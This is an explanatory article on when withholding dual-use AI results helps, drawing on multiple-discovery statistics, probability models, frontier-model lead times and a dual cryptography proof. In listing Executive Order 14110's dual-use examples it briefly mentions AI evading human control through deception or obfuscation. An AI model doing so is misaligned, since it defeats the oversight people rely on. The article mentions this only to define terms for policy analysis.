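# Delayed publication and parallel discovery of dual-use AI capabilities

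## What do parallel discovery and delayed publication mean?

Parallel discovery occurs when two or more groups reach the same result without copying it from one another. Historians of science also call this a multiple. Withholding means keeping back all or part of a result, a method or an AI model, temporarily or permanently. Delayed publication is withholding with the intention of publishing later. The two subjects are related because a group that withholds a dangerous result often assumes that nobody else has it, and that assumption can be wrong without anyone noticing. In a recent example of two groups holding similar findings, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly disclosed in December 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

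Scientific custom discourages delaying publication, because scientists credit a discovery to whoever publishes it first. They call this credit priority, and they say a researcher has been scooped when a rival publishes the same result first. A discoverer who delays can therefore lose priority even when the delay does the public no harm.

### Dual-use capabilities

A dual-use capability is something an AI system can do, or help people do, that serves both protection and serious harm. Finding flaws in software is the standard example. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* that a system that examines programs for vulnerabilities has both offensive and defensive applications, since an intruder can exploit the same flaw that the program's owner can repair. They doubt that AI researchers can simply avoid such work, because many of the tasks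 worth automating are themselves dual-use.

Definitions of dual use differ. European Union export law, according to EUR-Lex's summary *dual use export controls*, covers items, including software and technology, that people can use for both civil and military purposes. Brundage and colleagues include that sense and add a broader one that covers anything with both beneficial and harmful uses. A program that writes convincing messages for fraudsters has no particular military use, so it fits only the broader sense.

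The United States government wrote a narrower definition into Executive Order 14110, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order defines a "dual-use foundation model", a foundation model being a large general-purpose system trained on broad data. To qualify, a model needs at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and it must show, or be easy to modify so that it shows, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", the economy or public health. The order gives three examples:

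- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically;
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

A model still counts if its developer has added safeguards against these uses.

The order's definition is useful, but it applies to whole models, so it excludes a small specialised system however dangerous its one skill may be. It also lists only harms and doesn't require a capability to have a protective use, even though protective uses are what make withholding a dual-use capability a hard choice. The *Glossary* from NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, adopts the order's definition but cautions that not all foundation models display dual-use capabilities.

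President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Research Service interprets his Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, as treating advanced AI systems as potential dual-use tools. The new order relies on a new category, the "covered frontier model", but does not define it. It gave agencies until August 1, 2026 to define it based on cyber capabilities.

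### What a laboratory can keep back, and in what way

A laboratory with a dangerous result can withhold four separate things. The first is the fact that the result exists. The second is the method, meaning the ideas, steps and code that produced the result. The third is the evidence, meaning the data, test records or proofs that let other people check the claim. The fourth is the trained model that has the capability.

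A company can disclose a capability, the evidence for it, the method and the system separately. For example, it could announce that its AI system can break into banking software and demonstrate this to government testers without releasing the method or the system. Evidence is harder to release on its own because it often reveals the method. A working attack program proves that a flaw is real, but attackers can also use it. But defenders who receive only the claim have to spend money on protection without being able to check whether the claim is true.

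Shevlane and Dafoe's *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) divides the same material more finely, into basic insights, detailed results, code, datasets, trained networks and easy-to-use tools, and discusses who gains most from each. A strong scientific insight helps highly capable groups that had nearly reached it themselves. Code matters more to less capable groups, since the most capable could rebuild it from the paper. The trained model helps people who cannot afford the training. Publishing the paper but withholding the model therefore still helps groups that can train their own, while keeping the result from people who cannot afford to.

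Time and audience matter as well as content. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, split any release into three choices: what the researchers release, when, and to whom. The split helps to separate practices that people lump together as secrecy. Pure delay changes the timing, so that everyone gets everything, later. Partial publication changes the content: the paper comes out with the recipe missing. Restricted access changes the audience, because only vetted users may have the model, dataset or method. Permanent secrecy gives outsiders nothing, ever. (Seen from outside, a delay with no announced end looks just like permanent secrecy.)

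Real policies combine these. Staged release means publishing a model in steps, from weaker to stronger versions, while watching for misuse. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model whose larger versions it held back at first for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. In coordinated disclosure, a practice from software security, whoever finds a weakness tells those who can fix it first and the public after an agreed time.

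Open-weight models are at the open end, since anyone can download and run their trained parameters, or weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that nobody can recall the weights once they are released. By contrast, a company that runs a model on its own computers can watch how customers use it and cut off their access.

### How a second group gets there

A second group reaching the same capability may or may not prove that withholding it was pointless, depending on how that group got there. People tend to assume it does.

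When a second group develops a capability, it may have discovered it independently or replicated a published result. In 2019, two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and released a version of GPT-2. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that the students wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same, and that partial publication was therefore futile. The students' work is good evidence that withholding the weights while describing the model gives limited protection. It is hardly evidence of what would have happened had OpenAI said nothing, because the students knew what they were copying. The same caution applies to Brundage and colleagues' 2018 observation that other researchers reproduced many new AI algorithms within days or weeks. Those researchers mostly worked in an open field, and the speed of copying there is little evidence of how quickly researchers would rediscover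 results in a closed one.

Leaks and theft are a third way for the second group to get the result. The group might steal the weights, hire someone who reveals the result, or distill the model, which means training a new model on the old one's answers. Security helps protect against theft, but keeping a paper out of a journal does not.

Parallel discovery causes the most confusion when the discoveries have a common origin. Two laboratories may read the same papers, hire from the same small pool of researchers and use the same tools. If both reach the same result without copying each other, it counts as parallel discovery, but the two results are not statistically independent, since whatever brought one laboratory close probably brought the other close too. A laboratory in this position should treat its own success as evidence that its rivals are close to the same result. If the missing piece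 was a published technique, for example, its rivals have had access to it since publication.

Withholding a result slows only the people who would have learned it from the publication. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "counterfactual possession" for knowledge that an attacker would have acquired anyway. They conclude that publication most helps actors in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to apply a result but not to find it themselves.

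Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this idea mathematically. An actor without access to a withheld AI model has several routes to an adequate substitute, including independent development, theft, leakage, distillation and a rival's release. Let route $j$ succeed at a constant rate of $\lambda_j$ per year. If the routes are independent, the rates add up to $\lambda = \sum_j \lambda_j$. The average wait is then $1/\lambda$ years, and the chance of having a substitute after $t$ years is $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$.

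Commey's baseline sets $\lambda$ at 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for scattered defenders, which are illustrative values rather than measurements. At these rates, attackers take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders take 1.43. After one year of restriction, an attacker has a 61% chance of holding a substitute and a defender has a 50% chance, so the restriction has given attackers an advantage. In the model, this happens exactly when attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do.

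Commey does not conclude that the laboratory should release the capability. Opportunists, the petty criminals and pranksters, would almost never build or steal a substitute, so withholding keeps almost the whole capability from them. Whether the laboratory should release it depends on how much harm opportunists would do and how much damage an irreversible release might cause.

For this question, the weakness of Commey's model is that it assumes actors are independent. This rules out common shocks, which are events that speed up several actors at once. A widely read paper or a new generation of chips is such a shock, and it affects groups with a common origin at the same time. When that happens, the model will tend to overstate how far behind the others are.

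### Lead time and feasibility signals

Lead time is the time between one group's discovery and the next group's independent discovery of the same result. Suppose that in January laboratory A finds a way to break a widely used piece of software, and in May laboratory B independently finds the same method and publishes it immediately. If A tells the software's maintainers in January, they can repair it by April, before B publishes.

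A's lead time is four months and the repair takes three. If A tells only the maintainers, they finish the repair a month before B's paper appears, and the withholding has worked. If A publishes in January, attackers who can follow the paper have three months to exploit the flaw. If A tells nobody, A wastes four months of warning. The maintainers first learn of the flaw in May and finish the repair in August, so the public is also exposed for three months, but later.

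Now suppose that A announces in January that the software can be broken, without saying how. B had been dividing its people among five approaches to several problems. Now that it knows one of those problems has a solution, it moves everyone onto that problem and succeeds in March. The lead time has shrunk from four months to two, and the repair comes a month late. A's announcement was a feasibility signal, meaning anything that shows outsiders that a result is possible without showing them how to achieve it. A rumour, a demonstration or a sudden silence from a group that used to publish can also be a feasibility signal.

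This makes warning the defenders delicate. If A tells more people, the repair will be more complete, but a leak will also be more likely.

Commey writes the condition for a useful private head start as $T_P < \min\{T_S, \tau\}$. The defenders' protection must be in place, at time $T_P$, before attackers find their own way, at $T_S$, and before the planned publication, at $\tau$. In the invented example all the dates are known. In life $T_P$ and $T_S$ are uncertain, and averages can mislead. Suppose that defenders finish at a constant rate of $\mu$ per year. The chance that they win is then

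$$\frac{\mu}{\mu + \lambda_S}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu + \lambda_S)\tau}\right).$$

If defenders need three months on average ($\mu = 4$), attackers need more than twelve (Commey's rate of 0.95), and publication comes after six months, the defenders still lose about one time in four. Without planned publication, they would lose about one time in five.

Laboratory A does not know Laboratory B's timeline. Software researchers have a partial substitute in the rediscovery rate, the share of known but undisclosed flaws that someone else finds within a given period. For AI capabilities, outsiders often lack even the discovery dates. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, said in their cryptography statement that they would not publish exact discovery timelines, so outsiders cannot work out the lead time between them.

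### The dilemma

Publishing a dual-use result helps both attackers and defenders. Delaying publication favors defenders only if other groups take long enough to find the same result, someone tells the defenders about it in the meantime, and the defenders can use that time to prepare.

That last condition fails more often than people from computer security tend to expect. A software fix may take only weeks to write, and it spreads automatically over the internet. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a flaw in master-key systems that a researcher published in 2003. Anyone with one ordinary key to a building could work out the master key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. They argue that AI misuse is often similarly hard to fix. When criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, they exploited people's habit of recognising others by voice, which no software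 patch can change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They base this conclusion on features of the field rather than a count of cases, and they deliberately exclude the wider benefits of open science.

The University of Washington team behind Grover, a 2019 model built to generate fake news, published it, arguing that malicious actors could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the model itself. Much of the case for openness depends on the first claim, which Whittlestone and Ovadya partly accept. They say that if the motivation is strong enough, another group will probably develop the technology and release it anyway, but that a delay may still make a substantial difference if it gives people time to build defences.

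Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to disregard the prospect that someone else will soon publish the same work, and to ask instead "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Otherwise, ten laboratories could each publish because the other nine are about to. Each would be right about the others, and the result would get out even though all ten might have preferred to wait.

That seems right as a rule for deciding whether to publish, wherever laboratories can coordinate. But the rival's progress still matters, because a laboratory that decides to wait has to tell defenders how long they have, so it needs to estimate when the next group will develop the same capability.

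## How often do scientists make the same discovery independently?

Independent discovery seems to be common among famous results and rare among ordinary ones. Sociologists have listed hundreds of celebrated discoveries with more than one discoverer, but counts of ordinary papers suggest that only about 3% report a result that someone else also found independently. A laboratory holding back a dangerous result needs to know which of these groups its result resembles.

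### Lists of famous cases

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. The standard examples are calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, describes the hypothesis that sociologists drew from such cases, that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn to the problem. He adds that the hypothesis's own history supports it, since lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had been rediscovering it for at least a century and a half.

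Merton had published his own count in 1961. It covered 264 multiples, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four and 17 had five or more.

These lists don't show how often multiples occur, because they leave out discoveries made only once. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of the research, that the compilers never tried to survey all ideas, so their lists show only that multiples are possible.

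### Surveys and databases

In the spring of 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 American academics and asked whether another scientist had ever "anticipated", or scooped, them. According to Clancy, 63% said this had happened at least once and 16% said more than once. Hagstrom's own summary of the survey, *Competition in Science* (1974), adds that about a third worried about being scooped on their current work.

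The 63% covers a whole career. Only 1.2% of respondents said that someone had already anticipated their current project. Clancy assumes that respondents were halfway through their projects on average, and doubles the 1.2% to about 2.5% per project. At that rate, a scientist would need about 40 projects to have a 63% chance of being anticipated at least once, so the two figures are roughly compatible. Both depend on the scientists' own judgement that the rival's result was the same as theirs.

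Structural biology offers a better record. Researchers in this field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals often require them to deposit each finished structure in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive usually keeps a deposit confidential until the paper appears, so Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein could identify when two teams had been working separately on the same protein or a closely related one. Clancy reports that in the 2020 version of their study, which covers 1999 to 2017, 2.9% of proteins had rival teams. Because teams deposit structures late in a project, this figure leaves out races in which one team gave up before depositing, for example after reading its rival's paper.

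Michaël Bikard searched the medical literature for pairs of papers that reported the same discovery. He reasoned that when authors repeatedly cite the same two papers side by side in one parenthesis, they consider the two to be the same discovery. His program found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, a database of 29.3 million papers. The pairs look like real parallel discoveries because their texts are similar, they came out close together in time, and journals often printed them back to back.

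Dividing the pairs by all the papers in PubMed gives about 0.04%, but this understates the rate because a pair qualified only if each paper had at least five citations and at least three papers citing both were available in full text. Nobody seems to know how many papers meet those conditions. If one in ten does, the rate is about 0.4%. If one in a hundred does, it is 3.7%. (Clancy says the rate is well below 3% as long as at least one in a hundred qualifies, which doesn't quite match the 3.7% calculated here.) Bikard's database is much better for studying multiples than for estimating how common they are.

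Painter and colleagues estimated the rate of parallel discovery by tracking new vocabulary. They identified 3,488 technical words that entered papers on evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011 and stayed in use. For 197 of them (5.6%), more than one paper introduced the word in the same year. Clancy thinks 2–3% is more realistic, because some of these papers came from the same author.

Estimates based on patents are lower. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, so the patent office held an "interference" proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 of these between 1998 and 2014. Even if every case involved independent invention, they amount to only about 0.02% of successful applications from the period. Clancy also examines patents that examiners later cited when rejecting someone else's application as not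 new, and estimates that at most 8% of patented inventions are reinvented within a decade. He puts little weight on this figure because some of the later applicants may have copied, and other potential reinventors may have given up after finding the existing patent.

### The Poisson model

All these methods count only discoveries that somebody made, not those that researchers could have made but didn't. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, suggested a probability model that covers both, and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested it.

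The model starts with a stock of findable results and a large number of attempts, each with a small chance of success. It assumes that the attempts are independent, that every result is equally easy to find, and that nobody stops looking because somebody else has succeeded. The number of discoverers per result then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. If the average number of discoverers per findable result is $\mu$, the chance that a given result has exactly $k$ discoverers is

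$$P(k) = \frac{\mu^k e^{-\mu}}{k!}.$$

With an average of one discoverer per result ($\mu = 1$), this gives:

- missed by everyone: $P(0) = e^{-1} \approx 37\%$
- found once: $P(1) = e^{-1} \approx 37\%$
- found more than once: $1 - 2e^{-1} \approx 26\%$

Researchers therefore make 63% of the possible discoveries. Multiples are 26.4 of those 63.2 percentage points, which is 42%.

For 1,000 findable results, the model predicts 264 multiples, the same number Merton listed, so the two sets of numbers can be compared directly.

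| Discoverers | Merton's count | Poisson model, 1,000 results, average of one |
|---|---|---|
| None | unknown | 368 |
| One | not counted | 368 |
| Two | 179 | 184 |
| Three | 51 | 61 |
| Four | 17 | 15 |
| Five or more | 17 | 4 |

The Poisson distribution closely fits the data for discoveries with up to four independent discoverers. In *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his own papers, Simonton reports that the distribution accounts for almost all the variation in both Merton's count and Ogburn and Thomas's.

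The fit is less impressive than it looks, though. The total of 1,000 was chosen to make the sums agree, so only the proportions test the model, and there are no data for the top two rows, which hold nearly three quarters of the results. Simonton simulated six versions of the model, adding complications such as scientists telling one another about successes and failures, or some results being easier to find than others. All six produced the same pattern of doubles, triples and so on, but the number of results that everybody missed varied between them. The 37% for missed results is therefore the least secure number in the model. The 42% depends on the number of singletons (discoveries that only one person or team made), which is also unobserved.

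The model also fits the last row badly. Merton found four times as many large multiples as it predicts, probably because some problems attract far more people than others.

In this model, when a laboratory has just discovered something, the chance that somebody else finds it too is 63%, not 42%. If 1,000 results have an average of one discoverer each, there are 1,000 individual finds, of which 368 are solitary and 632 are shared. The 42% is lower because it is the share of discoveries that are multiples, and it counts each multiple once, however many discoverers it has. The model contains no dates, so it doesn't show whether the finds would be a week or thirty years apart.

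### What secrecy does to the record

Suppose now that each discoverer publishes only half the time, and that each decides independently of the others. Removing half the discoverers at random from a Poisson distribution leaves another Poisson distribution with half the average. The calculation is therefore the same with $\mu = 0.5$:

$$\frac{1 - e^{-0.5} - 0.5e^{-0.5}}{1 - e^{-0.5}} = \frac{0.090}{0.393} \approx 23\%.$$

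The visible share of multiples has fallen from 42% to 23%, although people are discovering exactly as much as before. The published record therefore makes parallel discovery look about half as common as it is.

If the laboratory finds a result and sees nothing about it in print, then by the same calculation, the number of others who have found it but not published still averages 0.5 under these assumptions. The chance that at least one exists is $1 - e^{-0.5}$, or 39%. An empty literature search lowers the chance that someone else has the result from 63% to 39%, which is mildly reassuring but far from showing that nobody else has it.

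The assumption that discoverers decide independently whether to publish is weak, because groups that find the same dangerous result may well see the same danger and all keep quiet. In the extreme case, where all the discoverers of a result publish or none do, half the discoveries go unpublished but multiples still make up 42% of the published ones, so that share would not reveal that anything had been withheld.

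Old papers sometimes reveal such unreported discoveries. Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist, left many discoveries unpublished, and *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts Merton's point that later scientists made the same discoveries without knowing about his. Those results still entered science, though perhaps later than if Cavendish had published them. Historians can identify such cases only when the unpublished work survives.

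### Ripe prerequisites, chance and genius

Ogburn and Merton favoured ripeness as the explanation. Once the prerequisites for a discovery exist, somebody will make it, and often several people will. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes Merton's strongest version, that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, when a discovery has only one discoverer, it is usually because that person published before the others could finish. If Merton is right, withholding a result only delays it until another group finds it.

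In his 1963 paper, Merton conceded that discoveries are inevitable only under "certain, still poorly identified, conditions". Historians usually don't know how many people tried and failed to solve a problem. Merton warned that if funders cut the number of groups working on a problem, the discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

Ripeness is also hard to show from a collection of cases. In *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, Whitty (2014) looked for causes and trends behind simultaneous discoveries such as Kuratowski's theorem in graph theory and Cook's theorem in theoretical computer science. He found many more examples, but only "some tenuous connections" between them.

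Simonton emphasises chance. In 1979 he compared the explanations using 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors. He looked at how often multiples of each size occurred, overall and within disciplines, and at whether eminent people took part in more multiples or more often came first. Chance explained the data best, followed by ripeness. He later estimated that people had missed over a third of the findable results. If chance matters this much, a withheld result might stay unfound for a long time even when everything needed to find it is available.

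The two accounts are more compatible than their supporters sometimes suggest. The Poisson model assumes that results can be found, and ripeness is a reasonable explanation of why they can be. Ripeness can also explain why $\mu$ is higher for some problems than for others. Chance then determines which groups succeed.

The third candidate is individual genius, but the evidence is against it as the main explanation. Brian Potter, in an essay reposted by (Roughly) Daily (2025), observes that a very low rate of multiple invention would suggest that progress depends on a few exceptional inventors. The low rates for ordinary papers and patents might seem to support this. If genius were the main explanation, however, the most important discoveries should have the fewest twins. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on proteins with rival teams received 26 citations over five years, against 17 for proteins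 with a single team. Hagstrom also found that frequently cited scientists were more likely to have been anticipated.

Merton accounts for genius by treating one great scientist as equivalent to many lesser ones, who together would eventually have made the same discoveries. An exceptionally strong laboratory might therefore have a longer lead than the number of its rivals suggests, though it could not expect to keep that lead forever.

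### What the counts get wrong

One problem is deciding when two discoveries are the same, since loose matching inflates the estimate. The Psychologist presents the electric lamps that Edison and Swan patented in 1879 as a single invention that had apparently become inevitable. Clancy adds a third inventor, Alexander Lodygin in Russia. Defining the invention as any lamp with a glowing filament yields more inventors than requiring a particular filament in a particular vacuum. *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026) notes critics' complaint that some discoveries fit the label of multiple discovery much more easily than others. The problem is smallest in mathematics, where researchers can often check whether two theorems are equivalent.

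For dangerous capabilities, though, loose matching, which counts discoveries as the same if they provide the same capability, is sometimes the right standard. If two groups find different ways to break the same lock, a historian of science might count two discoveries, but withholding only one of the methods won't keep the lock secure. Counts that require the same method would then underestimate how often withholding fails.

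The lists are also selective, which biases the estimate in both directions. Compilers start from famous discoveries, which attract more competitors, so their lists make multiples look more common than they are. But the lists also miss cases, and Simonton thinks they may greatly undercount multiples, especially those with only two or three discoverers. Merton thought scientists and their biographers tended to play down multiples and the resulting priority disputes.

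The biggest difficulty in predicting the effect of withholding a result is that publication discourages rediscovery. Once a result is published, researchers who might have rediscovered it read it and move on, partly because they can no longer win priority. The record therefore contains fewer multiples than it would if the first discoverer had withheld the result. The historian John Hedley Brooke summarises Merton's view of singletons as "merely forestalled multiples".

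In 2000 the US patent office began to disclose many applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted the patent. Lück and colleagues found that this reduced later applications that overlapped with pending ones by 5–15%. That reduction is modest, but it comes only from disclosing the same inventions earlier. Brannigan and Wanner proposed a modified Poisson model in which one discovery makes further discoveries of the same thing less likely. Simonton replied that in three datasets this effect was tiny and, if anything, in the opposite direction. His reply is limited evidence, because those datasets contain only multiples, and a group that stopped early would not appear in them.

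Wars provide a harsher test because they stop scientists on opposing sides from reading each other's work for years. Clancy describes a study of the First World War by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, in which citations to papers from the other side fell by 85% relative to their prewar share. The topics of the two sides' papers drifted further apart each year until the war ended, whereas the two sides should have kept making the same discoveries if science simply followed a path that everybody could see. The war surely also changed what scientists worked on, so isolation may not explain all of the drift.

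The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When contact improved, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems. Research can evidently be withheld for a long time when outsiders don't know it exists.

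### Why the estimates differ so much

The Poisson model implies that 42% of discoveries are multiples, whereas the protein data give 2.9%. The same formula would give 2.9% if the average number of discoverers per findable result were about 0.06 instead of one. Part of the gap arises because the lists include rediscoveries made years later, while the protein data capture only teams working at about the same time. Most of the rest probably comes from differences in importance, which a single average doesn't capture. Hill and Stein found that proteins likely to attract many citations also attracted many more teams, and that the busiest group of related proteins had almost 50 times as many deposits as the typical group.

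Clancy calculates that if a discoverer drops an idea and others have a constant 2–3% chance per year of publishing it, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have done so after 20 years. For an important idea, with an annual chance of 10%, that falls to 12%. The 10% is a guess, but there is good evidence that important ideas are more likely to be discovered independently. Clancy concludes that the ideas most at risk of being lost are those whose importance becomes clear only later, because few people were looking for them.

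If a laboratory's rivals could have seen in advance that a dual-use result was worth pursuing, the 3% figure is probably much too low, and the laboratory should expect others to make the same discovery. An accidental finding in a neglected area is much more likely to stay secret.

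## How often do AI groups reach the same capability at about the same time?

Leading AI companies often match one another's test scores within weeks or months. It is much less clear how often they make the same discovery independently, and nobody seems to have published a complete count.

The closest attempt is *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), which looks for simultaneous discoveries among papers from 2017 to 2025 at ICLR, a large annual machine learning conference. Its method comes from *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), a study of physics papers. The method gives each paper a "future vector", a list of numbers reflecting the later work that grew out of it. Two papers with nearly the same future vector may report the same discovery.

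The ICLR search began with 483,809 pairs of papers that came out in the same year, had similar future vectors and shared no authors. Only 162 of these pairs also had enough citations within the conference and a clear topic, and only 4 of those 162 had both papers on the same topic. A pair passed the study's check if later papers tended to cite the two papers together although neither cited the other. About 76% of the 80 best-ranked pairs passed, compared with 0.20% of the original pool.

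These numbers don't show that parallel discovery is rare in AI. AI researchers post drafts online as soon as they finish them, so a group that finishes second often reads the first group's draft and cites it. The second paper then looks like a follow-up, which is one explanation the study offers for its low count. The method also produces false matches. Of 80 highly cited physics papers that it flagged, 64 were simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of those, one team had spread its findings over several papers. And a conference count misses work that companies don't publish, which often includes the methods behind their best models.

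### Near-coincidences since 2022

The table below lists some of the clearest cases. For general-purpose models, it uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI calculates by combining results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score. The table gives announcement or release dates because companies rarely say when they first had a capability.

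| Capability | Groups and dates | Gap | What was public beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making video from a text description | Meta's Make-A-Video (September 29, 2022); Google's Imagen Video (October 5, 2022) | 6 days | Text-to-image systems; a Google paper from April 2022 on generating video with the same technique |
| Long step-by-step reasoning | OpenAI's o1-preview (September 12, 2024); DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 (both January 20, 2025) | 130 days to the two Chinese models, which came out together | o1's scores and a general description of its training, without the recipe |
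| ECI score of 147.1 | OpenAI's o3 (April 16, 2025); xAI's Grok 4 (July 9, 2025) | 84 days | An announcement of o3 in December 2024; the DeepSeek and Moonshot reports |
| ECI score of 149.6 to 149.8 | OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (November 13, 2025); Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (November 24, 2025) | 11 days | GPT-5, which scores 150.0, available since August |
| ECI score of 155.6 to 155.9 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex (both February 5, 2026) | Same day | GPT-5.2 Pro, which scores 154.7, available since December |
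| Proof that efficient unclonable encryption exists | Ananth and Sahai; Ragavan (both July 23, 2026) | 3 hours 18 minutes | The open problem, a very similar scheme, and the AI model that both teams used |

Six days is far too short to build a video generator, so Google can't have copied Meta's. Video was a fairly obvious next step by then. Text-to-image systems such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2 had impressed many people that spring, and Google researchers had already shown how to extend diffusion, the technique behind many of these systems, to video.

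OpenAI said that it had trained o1, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good answers) to work through a long chain of thought, and that scores rose with more training and more time to think. It hid the raw chains of thought and kept the details of the training secret. DeepSeek had a preview of its own reasoning model out by November 20, 2024, 69 days after OpenAI's announcement. The reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot published in January described similar methods. Both companies used rewards that a computer could check automatically, and neither used the elaborate search procedures that many outsiders had guessed were behind o1. Neither could have copied the other's report, so this looks like parallel discovery of a method, although OpenAI's announcement had already given both companies strong evidence that such a method existed.

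The same-day releases of February 2026 are weaker evidence of simultaneous progress than they seem. Companies choose release dates partly based on what their competitors are doing, so two models released together may have been ready weeks apart. Sometimes an outside event sets the date. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 because the contest took place then.

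### Epoch's measures of leads and lags

Epoch tracks which model has the highest ECI score and counts the days until a company releases a higher-scoring one. OpenAI's GPT-4, released on March 14, 2023, led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but the new leader often came from the same company as the old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its successor, OpenAI's o1, for another 98, which kept the company ahead for 194 consecutive days. In 2025 OpenAI's o3-pro lost the lead to GPT-5, which by Epoch's dates and scores lost it to GPT-5 Pro. A company can therefore stay ahead for much longer than seven weeks even if its individual models do not.

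The measure also errs in the other direction, because a rival can match the leader's capability without taking the lead. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 0.3 points below GPT-5.3 Codex, well within the margin of error. Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, however small, and says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. It also recalculates old scores when it adds benchmarks, so the list of leaders is retrospective and people at the time might not have recognised it.

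Epoch AI directly measures how far open-weight models lag behind the overall leader. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the overall leader was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. To test for significance, Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark scores and recalculated the index. If the open model beat the older leader in at least 5% of the samples, Epoch treated it as having plausibly caught up.

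That standard is lenient, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher. The true gap may be even longer, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and because companies don't always release their best closed models.

Estimates differ on whether the lag is shrinking. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, finds that open models take half as long to catch up in each generation as in the one before, counting from the generation's first closed model. Epoch's average lag was three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so by its measure the lag has grown slightly. The two analyses measure from different starting points, which may account for some of the disagreement.

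### Why equal scores don't show parallel discovery

An index combines many tests, so two models can reach the same total with different strengths. They can also take very different amounts of computation to train. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scores 142.0 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 141.8, but Epoch estimates that Anthropic used about eight times as much computation to train its model.

Equal scores don't show that two companies developed a capability independently either. One may have distilled the other's model, or tuned its own to do well on the public tests. General scores also hide individual skills, which is the more important problem for withholding. A laboratory that withholds one dangerous skill can infer little from a rival's similar overall score about whether the rival's model has that skill too.

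Mathematical proofs are much easier to compare, because a reader can check whether two theorems are the same and whether the arguments match. The last case in the table is therefore unusually informative.

### Two proofs in one day

On July 23, 2026, Prabhanjan Ananth of UC Santa Barbara and Amit Sahai of UCLA submitted a quantum cryptography paper to a preprint server. Three hours and 18 minutes later, Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, submitted a proof of the same result. UC Santa Barbara's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* says that neither team knew of the other. Both credited the central idea to the same AI model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra.

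The result concerns unclonable encryption, which relies on the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Suppose an attacker intercepts an encrypted message, splits it between two accomplices, and later tells them both the key. The scheme should stop the accomplices from both reading the message. If the message is a single bit, they can always succeed half the time by agreeing on a guess in advance, so the aim is to keep their chances very close to one half. Anne Broadbent and Sébastien Lord introduced the modern framework in 2019. Every scheme since then had been too slow to use, had let the attackers do noticeably better than one half, or had needed extra assumptions or keys that were themselves quantum states.

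The new scheme encodes the bit in $n$ qubits, or quantum bits. The key is a random string of Pauli operators, which are four basic operations on a qubit labelled $I$, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$. Each string except the one made only of $I$s defines a measurement with two possible outcomes, $+1$ and $-1$. The sender encrypts a 0 as a random state that gives $+1$ and a 1 as a random state that gives $-1$, and anyone with the key can make the measurement and read the bit. Ragavan (2026), in *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates*, proves that Bob and Charlie both succeed with probability at most

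$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{2^n}{4^n - 1}}.$$

With 20 qubits this is about 50.05%.

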